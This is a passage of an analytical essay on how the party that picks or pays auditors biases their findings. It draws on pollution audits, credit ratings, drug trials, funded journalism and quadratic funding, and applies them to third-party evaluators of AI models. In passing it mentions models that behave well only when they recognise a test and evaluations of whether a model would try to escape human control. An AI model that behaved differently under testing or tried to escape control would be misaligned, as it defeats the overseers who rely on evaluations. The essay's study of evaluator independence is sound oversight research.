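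Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) picks auditors at random from a panel and pays them itself, while the factories pay the board a set annual fee. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules allow audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, and leave the fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

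The national rules also give the government considerable power over auditors. The ministry appoints the agency that registers them and can revoke the appointment at any time. When an auditor's report contradicts an official's, the official's report prevails. Auditors may have less to fear from factories, but they have little protection if the government dislikes their findings.

### Laboratory experiments

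In a laboratory, researchers can change one part of the arrangement at a time. But these experiments are less realistic, because participants usually play for small sums and their careers are not at stake.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets where they could directly observe when an auditor gave up its independence. Auditors did so significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. Giving investors this power also increased the total value the markets created, so the investors' gain was not simply a transfer from managers.

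Professional auditors seem to respond in a similar way. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a survey experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China. Their answers showed more independence when a regulator designated the auditor. Survey answers are weaker evidence than conduct, but these came from people who knew the job.

These two experiments moved the power to choose from one party to another. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, went further and separated choosing from paying. Their participants played suppliers and the auditors who check how responsibly suppliers behave, for instance towards their workers. Some auditors were paid by a supplier that had chosen them, some by a supplier that had not, and some received no payment from the supplier. The payment was hard to overlook because the auditor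 had to wait at a screen until the supplier clicked a button to pay, as an online appendix explains.

Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence against the supplier looked bad. Those the supplier had paid but not chosen were no more lenient than the rest. Pensamiento and Valdés suggest that stopping suppliers from choosing their auditors might be enough to prevent this leniency, even if suppliers still pay them.

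This is the most direct evidence on the question that the Gujarat trial left open, and it favours assigning auditors over changing who pays them. It doesn't settle the question, because one click on a screen is very different from a contract worth millions. But it fits the economic models, in which payment matters mainly because the payer can stop it. A supplier that must pay whichever auditor is assigned can't threaten to do that.

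Pensamiento and Valdés also looked at why the auditors were lenient. The auditors seem to have been returning a favour to the suppliers that had chosen them; their opinion of those suppliers had not improved. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a more troubling result. In its experiments, people with ties to an interested party made biased judgements in public and similar ones in private, where they had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore and colleagues inferred that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

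The right remedy depends on whether the bias is deliberate. A checker who knowingly returns a favour can stop when the favour stops or when a back-check becomes likely. But a bonus for accuracy will not do much to change a checker who sincerely sees the evidence the client's way, because they think they are already accurate.

In Gujarat, deliberate misreporting seems to have been a larger problem than the bias that Moore and colleagues found, since the same firms gave different kinds of reports under the two sets of rules at the same time. That bias is probably a bigger danger in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, because deciding whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test leaves much more room for wishful thinking than reading a pollution meter does.

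### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two big American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged the investors who used the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bond.

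Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this accident of timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in bonds cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

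S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A change in S&P's methods in 1974 would not easily explain that pattern.

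A change this small would be hard to detect without two ratings of the same bond. This may help explain why, as Skreta and Veldkamp noted, ratings showed no obvious upward drift for decades after issuers began to pay for them.

Issuers in the ratings market both chose and paid the agency, so the study does not contradict the experiment in which payment alone made no difference. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise to issuers' bargaining power, since an issuer that pays for ratings can also threaten to stop. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, which found a wider gap between an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

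The comparison cannot show which ratings were right. S&P may have been accurate while investors paid and too generous afterwards, or too strict while investors paid and accurate afterwards. Payment by investors may also bias ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research that found investor-paid agencies' ratings leaned towards the positions their clients held. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. They also found less bias where the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the rating.

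This is a reason for caution about having the users of AI evaluators' reports pay for them. If an insurer or a large customer paid, the evaluator would no longer depend on the lab, but the new payer might also want a particular answer.

### Italian towns and their auditors

A 2011 change in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until then, mayors could appoint the auditors who checked their towns' budgets, which Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* calls quasi-patronage. The national government then began assigning auditors at random as part of an austerity package.

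The rest of the package took effect everywhere at once, but each town kept its old auditor until that auditor's term ended. Because the terms ended at different times, some towns had a randomly assigned auditor while others still had one the mayor had picked. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared how the finances of the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences, to separate the effect of the new appointments from that of the rest of the package. The method assumes that the two groups' finances would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible if the end of an auditor's term had nothing to do with how the town was doing.

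Random assignment broke the personal connections between auditors and mayors. Towns with assigned auditors then ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more of their debt, largely by raising more tax, and the improvement lasted. The effect was larger in towns where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest before the reform, as one would expect if independence was the cause.

The effect also grew with the auditor's expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between bias and information. A mayor may pick a friend, but may also pick someone who knows the town and the work. Assigning auditors by lottery can reduce that favoritism, but the assigned auditor may understand less.

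Vannutelli did not have back-checks, so the study measures what towns did after the reform, not how many false reports the auditors had been signing. The reform took influence away from mayors, and surpluses and debt repayment rose, as the national government wanted. A resident who was paying more tax might have judged the new auditors differently.

### From chimneys to AI models

In both laboratory markets and Italian auditing, checkers became more lenient when the party they checked could choose or dismiss them, and removing that choice was central to the Gujarat package. There is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be different. The evidence is much weaker for changing who pays while the AI company still picks the evaluator. If a reform can change only one of the two, it should take the choice of evaluator away from the company.

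A reform that cut false reports by 80 percent in Gujarat could have a smaller and less visible effect on AI evaluation, where there is probably less outright falsehood to remove. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than it cost to take the measurements, and many apparently made up their numbers. AI evaluators, by contrast, publish methods, disclose redactions and sometimes criticise the labs they work with.

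Random assignment also works better in a large market. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 27 audit firms worked under the new rules, so a factory that did one of them a favour could expect to draw that firm about one time in 27. If only three evaluators are qualified to test a model for some danger, a lab that does one of them a favour will draw it one time in three, and the lab could easily do favours for all three. Rules against conflicts of interest shrink the pool further, because each evaluator with a spouse or a former colleague at the lab has to drop out.

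Differences in skill make random assignment harder. Gujarat's auditors all took the same kinds of samples, but an AI evaluator that is good at detecting deception in models may know little about laboratory biology. A lottery among all evaluators would sometimes pick one without the right expertise, and Vannutelli's result on expertise suggests that this would remove much of the benefit. A separate lottery for each kind of test would avoid the mismatch but leave very few evaluators in each.

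Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of work, as it does for a financial auditor learning a client's books. That conflicts with Tirole's advice to keep such relationships short. A two- or three-year term that the lab cannot extend or cut short might be a fair compromise, though nobody has tested one on AI evaluators.

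Back-checks partly carry over to AI evaluation. They should be easier in one respect, because a chimney's smoke changes from day to day, whereas a second evaluator can repeat a test on an identical copy of a model if the lab preserves that version and gives both evaluators the same access. A false report should then be fairly easy to catch if the finding is a score on a defined test.

But much of an evaluator's work has no measurable standard like Gujarat's limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. When two evaluators disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control, no agreed measure shows which of them is wrong. A bonus for matching the second opinion would mostly teach evaluators to guess what their colleagues will conclude. Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, but it is probably the part of the reform that would transfer worst to AI evaluation. The back-checker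 must also have no prospect of winning the lab's business, and such people are scarce in a small field.

Gujarat's factories were also required to take part, and almost a third still filed no report even though they faced closure for it. A lab that takes part voluntarily can leave if the lottery assigns it an evaluator it dislikes, so an assignment scheme probably needs a law or a binding contract behind it. This applies to proposals for a fund that assigns evaluators and for government-licensed verifiers. Somebody also has to act on the reports. In Gujarat only the factories that feared a penalty cleaned up. A lab that can release its model whatever the evaluator finds has little reason to fix problems, like a factory that is slightly over the limit and doesn't expect a penalty.

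These studies examined shifts of power among factories, companies, investors, mayors and public authorities, but none examined taking power away from a donor. The research money in Gujarat came from funders with no obvious interest in whether a particular mill passed, whereas a donor with strong views about AI would have an interest in the results of evaluations. Random assignment could still limit such a donor's influence over which evaluator examines which lab, but it would not stop the donor from deciding which evaluators exist to be assigned.

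A fund could learn more by running its own trial. There are too few labs to divide into two groups, but each lab releases several models, and each release involves many tests. The fund could let the lab choose the evaluator for some tests and assign one at random for others, then have a third party repeat a sample of both. This would give the first count of softened results in AI evaluation, at least for tests that produce numerical scores.

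## Statistical studies of sponsored research and funded journalism

Researchers who study sponsorship in medicine and journalism usually compare work that an interested party paid for with work that it did not, because they can rarely assign payers at random, as the economists did in Gujarat. These comparisons are weaker evidence, but they cover donors, whom the trials left out, and they show how a payer can influence a report even when every number in it is true.

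### Drug companies and medical studies

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. For this review, Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

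Lundh and colleagues compare sponsored studies with other studies using a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
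| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of all independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the manufacturers' studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on effectiveness as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises an earlier version of the review for family doctors. That version put the ratio for effectiveness at 1.24, so the estimate changed little as the evidence grew.

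Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers usually check whether a trial assigned treatments by chance, whether staff could guess the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report omits outcomes that the researchers measured. Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturers' studies did as well as others on all these points and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who got which treatment. They concluded that sponsorship brings a bias the standard checklists miss. Lisa Bero, who worked on the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a separate source of bias.

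A more innocent explanation is that companies know their products and pay mainly for trials they expect to win. Their results would then be better without any bias, and a comparison like this one cannot rule that out. This explains less well why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, because a better drug should produce better results but gives nobody a reason to overstate them. That finding rests on only six papers, and its confidence interval almost reaches 1.

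More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials funded entirely by industry and 80 percent of those funded jointly with others. Co-funders may restrain a sponsor, which would be encouraging for pooled funds, but companies may also seek co-funders mainly when they are less sure of the result.

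*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry money found larger benefits. One likely reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it a lot of money. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

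An AI lab is in a similar position. It has good reason to want the truth when it hires an evaluator months before release to find out what needs fixing, but less reason when it needs a report to publish alongside the model.

### How true numbers can mislead

The reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can affect a study, none of which requires inventing data: the question, the design, the conduct of the trial, the analysis, the choice of results to report, and "spin" in the conclusions.

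The choice of comparison is probably the easiest to see. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50 patients in 100, while an older drug helps 55 at its usual dose and 45 at a low dose, and a placebo helps 30. A sponsor that tests its new drug against the placebo or the low dose can truthfully report an advantage, and doctors may never learn that the older drug works better at its usual dose.

Something like this may have happened with statins. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews studies of whether the drugs are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin good value compared with the alternatives, including rival companies' statins. Two drugs cannot each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same dose and price, so at least some of these studies must have used different assumptions.

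A sponsor can also commission several studies and publish only the ones it likes, which produces the same bias as shopping for credit ratings. A checklist would not reveal this, because reviewers can apply it only to studies they can find.

Blind testing doesn't prevent bias if someone who knows whose product is being tested chooses which tests to repeat. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, describe earlier work by Reuter on *Wine Spectator*, which says it rates wines blind. The magazine rated advertisers' wines slightly higher than other wines, after allowing for the ratings of a competitor that takes no advertising. About half of the difference was associated with the magazine selectively retasting advertisers' wines.

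AI evaluators could run into the same problem. Suppose a test of a model is so noisy that it gives an alarming result half the time. If the lab asks for one repeat only if the first result is alarming, and the evaluator reports the latest run, only a quarter of the reports will be alarming. A rule that fixes the number of runs in advance would prevent this.

### Advertisers and the press

Reuter and Zitzewitz studied mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. They chose funds because anyone can later measure how well a recommended fund did, which is harder with cars or wine. They collected mentions of funds published from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, and in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Editors at all three magazines had stated in print that advertisers did not influence content.

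*Money* published a yearly list of 100 recommended funds. A fund had a 3.0 percent chance of appearing on it if its company had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine over the past year, and a 1.3 percent chance if the company had not advertised there. Good companies might advertise more, so Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds with similar returns, costs, sizes and independent ratings, and accounted for each company's total advertising. The link with advertising in the same magazine remained. They estimated that eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list would have just missed it without the advertising. At the other two magazines, advertising changed more than a fifth of the favourable mentions. They found no such link at the newspapers.

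Readers' interest in the funds they had seen advertised does not easily explain the pattern either, because it should have produced more criticism of advertisers' funds as well as more praise, and only the praise increased. Companies that had just started advertising in *Money* were also more likely to appear on its next list than companies that had not. Reuter and Zitzewitz acknowledged that they could not exclude every other explanation, because companies were not randomly assigned to advertise, but they thought bias was the most likely one.

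The bias appeared in the publications that relied most on fund advertising. Fund companies supplied 15 to 28 percent of the magazines' advertising revenue, but only 1 to 4 percent of the newspapers'. Five publications are too few to identify a safe percentage, and magazines differ from newspapers in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that capping each donor's share may not prevent bias. *Money* would easily have met a 20 percent limit on any one advertiser, because the whole fund industry supplied only 15 percent of its advertising revenue. A cap for AI evaluators would probably have to count donors with the same interest as one donor.

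The bias seems to have cost readers little. The funds that advertising pushed onto the lists later earned about as much as the ones they displaced, mainly because the magazines were not good at picking winners. Independence can remove a reason to mislead readers, but it does not make a reviewer skilled. *Consumer Reports*, which takes no advertising, was no better at picking funds. Its recommended American share funds did slightly worse than similar funds, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

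*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie et al., 2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a cleaner test of advertisers' influence than fund recommendations, because manufacturers want less coverage of them and readers want more. The newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. They could do this without printing anything false, just as an evaluator could mention a dangerous behaviour in an appendix but leave it out of the summary.

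### Government advertising in Argentina

Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to corruption in the national government with how much the government spent on advertising in each paper each month between 1998 and 2007. When the spending rose by one standard deviation, coverage of the scandals fell by 0.23 of a front page a month, or 18 percent of a standard deviation in coverage.

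Di Tella and Franceschelli distinguish two possible explanations, collusion, in which the government exchanges money for silence, and affinity, in which it advertises in papers that already like it. To separate the two, they compared each paper with itself under the same president, since a paper's sympathies should not change much from month to month. Papers still covered fewer scandals when they received more money. This link disappeared for scandals that did not involve the government.

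The researchers do not claim to have shown which came first. The newspapers may have held back because the government was paying them, or the government may have cut its spending on newspapers that refused to hold back. An AI evaluator with a government grant would have reason to worry about either possibility.

The order of events is clearer in one provincial case. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province then withdrew nearly all its advertising from the paper. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in September 2007 that this had violated the paper's right to free speech. A small organisation might not have survived the wait of almost five years.

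Private advertising did not always make up for lost government advertising. The magazine *Noticias* sued the national government for refusing to advertise in it, and its editor then noticed that private advertising had fallen by half while circulation kept growing. Di Tella and Franceschelli point out that many Argentine companies depended heavily on government decisions. According to a summary of their study by Nieman Lab, a site that covers research on journalism, the two larger newspapers were less sensitive to government advertising than the two smaller ones.

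### Foundations and newsrooms

Fund companies and governments wanted favorable treatment in particular stories, while foundations more often want coverage of a subject. Columbia Journalism Review cites an estimate that foundations have given $11 billion to nonprofit journalism worldwide since 2009, but Lincoln (2025) reviewed the scholarship on these gifts and found little of it. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, in which people can describe how they deal with a donor but can't know what they would have published without one.

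In *Donor Power and the News*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2017) spent a year following the newsroom of IRIN, an online agency that reported on humanitarian crises. IRIN belonged to the United Nations until the end of 2014, when the UN closed it after disputes over editorial freedom. The foundation of a Malaysian businessman, Jho Low, then pledged $25 million to keep it going. Scott and colleagues recorded changes in what IRIN published and whom it wrote for. They found that the donor influenced IRIN only indirectly, and always in line with values the journalists already held. The arrangement ended within a year, amid allegations that Low had helped to misappropriate money from a Malaysian state fund, but IRIN survived. Because the case is unusual, it provides little evidence of how often donors behave this way.

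In 2019 Scott and colleagues published a broader study, based on 74 interviews with people at ten foundations, thirteen nonprofit news outlets and nine organisations that pass foundation money on to journalists. The foundations said they worked hard to protect the journalists' independence. They rarely advertised what they wanted to fund, because they feared that outlets would rush to offer it. Instead, foundation staff and editors talked informally until they found what they called "areas of alignment". At the Gates Foundation this could take a year, and in one case it took almost three.

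Most of the foundations paid for projects on set themes and wanted evidence that the coverage had an impact. Journalists did not describe this as interference, but they knew that showing impact improved their chances of another grant. One editor said that the emphasis on gathering evidence "changes what you do".

The interviews also show that having many donors adds administrative work. Outlets and foundations both disliked heavy dependence on one donor, but each additional donor wanted its own reports on its own schedule. Large outlets hired people to do this work, while small outlets often had their editors do it. A limit on any one donor's funding could create the same problem for a small AI evaluator, whose best researchers might end up writing reports for several foundations instead of testing models.

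Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson were more critical of foundations. They did more than 40 interviews at American nonprofit newsrooms and the foundations that fund them, and concluded that foundation money "is often premised on editorial influence", as Nieman Lab (2020) reports. Many of the journalists were sceptical of their funders when they could speak anonymously, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams may also have meant different things by influence. A foundation that pays for a year of reporting on malaria has chosen the subject, even if it leaves all the writing to the journalists.

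### Findings, subjects and selection

WNET, a public television station in New York, illustrates both kinds of influence. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the station faced public criticism over the influence of David Koch, a large donor and board member, on the airing of a documentary that featured him prominently. Koch had an interest in how that one film portrayed him. The station later accepted $3.5 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation for a series called "Pension Peril". That gift helped decide what the station would cover, and perhaps from which angle, before any journalist had found anything out.

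Written firewalls deal mainly with findings. Richard Tofel, a former president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, told the Capital Research Center that nobody outside the newsroom, including the board, could see a story before publication. Under that rule, donors could not ask for changes to a draft. Tofel also recalled a few donors who had expected more influence and "ended up walking away".

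ProPublica could afford to lose the donors who left. But those who stayed were presumably content with its choice of subjects, and a firewall doesn't help newsrooms whose subjects no donor likes. The economic models leave out this selection, in which donors pick people who already agree with them. The long search for "alignment" probably makes selection more effective, because the foundation gets to know the journalists well before it signs the grant.

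Researchers can detect pressure from funders by tracking the same recipient as its funding changes, as in the studies of Argentine newspapers and new advertisers. Funders' selection of recipients is harder to detect, because a recipient's work may not change at all and outsiders rarely see rejected proposals. Measuring selection would require a list of all applicants and a record of what the unsuccessful ones went on to do.

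This suggests different remedies for different funders of AI evaluators. Back-checks, or barring a lab from choosing its evaluator, can help when the lab wants to change a finding, but not when a philanthropist's funding choices leave some risks unstudied. In that case, the best protection is another funder with different interests.

### The dispute over Tarbell fellowships

These questions have also caused a dispute in AI journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains journalists for three months and then pays for them to spend nine months at a news organisation, according to its *Fellowship* page. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about one of these fellows.

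The fellow had written that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and also funds Tarbell. OpenAI objected to this connection, not to the reporting. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

Tarbell replied that it has a strict firewall and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy work, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but still advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, Tani's employer, briefly had a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any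 of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The dispute produced no evidence that a donor had changed a story. The stronger criticism is that funding influences which subjects get covered. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting jobs can easily keep an AI reporter whom somebody else pays, and readers may get more AI stories than the editors would have paid for themselves. Whether that is bad depends on how much coverage AI deserves, which Tarbell's donors and critics disagree about.

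NBC's disclosure also named a minor donor, the Future of Life Institute. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database compiled from public sources, lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell. The Institute gave about 1 percent, while Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the fortunes of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave 89 percent. A reader who knew only about the Institute's gift would have had little idea who paid for the fellowship. But NBC had a reason to name the Institute, which was in the story.

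Tarbell has since expanded. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would give grants directly to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for a video podcast at NPR, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI committed another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme on AI in local newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a further $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An OpenAI executive told Axios that these partnerships serve the company's mission and are not commercial imperatives.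 The possible conflict is the same as Tarbell's, though none of this shows that OpenAI gets gentler coverage. A newsroom with money from both OpenAI and Tarbell has at least one funder who might dislike any given story about AI.

### What disclosure can do

Disclosing who funded a study mostly reveals bias and does little to correct it. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, yet industry-funded trials still favour the industry's products more often than other trials do. Publishing a study's plan, or protocol, does not seem to be enough either. Among 409 of the most cited trials from 2019 to 2022, 90 percent of those with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84 percent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 409 trials shared their data.

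A reader who learns that a company paid for a study still doesn't know how much to discount it. Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, compared with 64 of every 100 sponsored ones, and that bias accounts for the whole gap. Then about 14 of the 64 favourable sponsored studies owe their result to the sponsor, but the reader can't tell from the disclosure which 14. Ignoring all 64 would discard a lot of sound research.

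Disclosure is more useful to people who study many reports at once. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored and independent studies only because so many of the studies named their funders. If AI evaluators published who paid for each report, who chose the evaluator and what else the payer provided, researchers could make the same comparison for AI, though it would take years because there are so few labs and evaluators.

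Naming the funder is also the least informative kind of disclosure. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, notes that journals often fail to enforce their own rules on describing the sponsor's role in designing, conducting and publishing a study. An evaluator's readers would similarly learn more from knowing whether the lab picked the tests or asked for any to be repeated than from its name alone.

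A statement attached to a published report cannot reveal the reports that were never published. In medicine, researchers have to register trials before they start, so that others can look for missing results. A public list of the evaluators a lab has hired would do the same for AI if the lab added each one when it commissioned the work. With applicants' consent, donors could also publish short descriptions of the proposals they reject. Outsiders could then see which questions went unfunded, and another funder could decide whether to pay for the work.

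## Quadratic funding: the formula and the record of real rounds

A philanthropist can shape a field without pressuring anyone, just by choosing whom to fund. Quadratic funding gives part of that choice to the public, whose gifts determine each project's share of the sponsor's matching pool. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones to fund. People benefit from a public good, such as open-source software, news or a published evaluation of an AI model, whether or not they have paid for it.

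### The formula

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the gifts of n donors and F is the project's total funding. The gifts cover part of F, and the sponsor pays the rest, called the match.

Suppose 100 people give an evaluator $100 each. The square root of 100 is 10, the 100 roots add up to 1,000, and the square of 1,000 is 1,000,000. The evaluator should therefore receive $1,000,000, with $10,000 from the donors and $990,000 from the sponsor. If one person gives $10,000 instead, the root is 100 and its square is 10,000, so the sponsor adds nothing. When all the gifts are equal, F is the number of donors times the total they gave.

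The match comes entirely from pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of its two gifts, which is $200 in the example, and 100 donors form 4,950 pairs. This favours large groups. If the 100 donors split evenly between two evaluators, each evaluator gets $250,000, and the two together get half of what a single evaluator backed by all 100 would get. Buterin and colleagues welcome this because it discourages fragmentation. In AI evaluation it could be a drawback, since back-checks need a second evaluator.

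### Why the rule is efficient in theory

The rule is meant to solve the free-rider problem. If 100 people would benefit equally from an evaluator's work, ordinary giving stops when another dollar of funding is worth only a dollar to each of them, even though it would still be worth $100 to the group. Funding is efficient when another dollar is worth one dollar to the group.

Under the quadratic rule, an extra dollar from a donor raises funding by more than a dollar. If S is the sum of the square roots of the gifts, total funding F is S². By calculus, an extra dollar from someone who has given c raises F by S/√c, which is $100 in the example. That donor keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only √c/S to them, or one cent in the example. These values add up to 1 across all donors because the numerators add up to S. Together, the donors therefore value another dollar of funding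 at one dollar, so funding is at the efficient level, even when the gifts differ in size.

Buterin and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- Every donor is one person whom the organiser can identify.
- Donors care only about their own benefit and do not coordinate.
- Donors know how much others value the projects, although the result does not depend heavily on this.
- Each donor's benefit has a value in dollars, grows more slowly as funding rises, and does not depend on what other projects receive.
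- People start with fair shares of money.
- Somebody pays the full match, and donors ignore its cost.

The assumption that donors are selfish fits AI evaluation poorly, because people probably give to it out of concern for everyone. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved that quadratic funding provides too much money when donors also value benefits to other people. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but many sympathisers give to the second project on that one person's behalf. As the number of sympathisers grows, the second project takes the entire pool.

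### Sharing a limited pool

No sponsor can promise an unlimited match, so in practice the sponsor fixes the size of the pool and the organiser scales every match down by the same factor. Suppose the pool is $100,000 and a rival evaluator has raised $10,000 from 25 people who gave $400 each. The square root of each gift is 20, and the 25 roots add up to 500. Squaring that sum gives $250,000, which is the $10,000 raised plus a match of $240,000. The two evaluators' matches total $1,230,000, or 12.3 times the pool, so the organiser divides each by 12.3. The first evaluator gets about $80,500 and the rival about $19,500, even though each raised the same amount from donors.

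Scaling down the match weakens the efficiency result. If the match were divided by 12.3, 100 equal donors would stop giving when another dollar of funding was still worth about $11 to them together. That figure would be $100 under ordinary giving, and the ideal is $1.

Real pools have often fallen further short of the formula than this. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds held in late 2020 by Gitcoin, a platform where people give cryptocurrency to open-source software and other public goods. In the main categories, full matches under the formula ended up at about 12 to 120 times the money available. At 120 times, another dollar would still be worth about $55 to the 100 donors. New sponsors increased the main pools by 25 percent during one round, but the number of donors grew so fast that the scaling hardly changed.

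### Splitting one gift among many accounts

Suppose a lab wants to help a third evaluator known for mild reports. If the lab gives $10,000 as a single donor, the gift earns no match. But if it splits the money among 100 accounts that give $100 each, which is known as a Sybil attack, the formula treats them like the 100 real donors and calls for a match of $990,000.

| Evaluator | Gifts | Match if the lab gives openly | Match if the lab uses 100 accounts |
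|---|---|---|---|
| Popular evaluator | 100 gifts of $100 | $80,500 | $44,600 |
| Rival | 25 gifts of $400 | $19,500 | $10,800 |
| Lab's favourite | $10,000 from the lab | $0 | $44,600 |

For $10,000, the lab has moved $44,600 of the sponsor's money to its favourite and taken $35,900 from the popular evaluator. With 200 accounts it would move $61,800. The lab doesn't need to threaten anyone or even tell its favourite about the gifts.

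A project's owner can commit fraud by donating to it from several accounts and keeping the payout. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, the organiser scales the formula down to a tenth, and someone gives x dollars from each of 20 accounts, which costs 20x and returns 40x. They conclude that fraud becomes profitable above ten accounts. But under their rule for limited pools, the project also keeps nine tenths of the direct gifts, another 18x, so even two accounts would make a profit.

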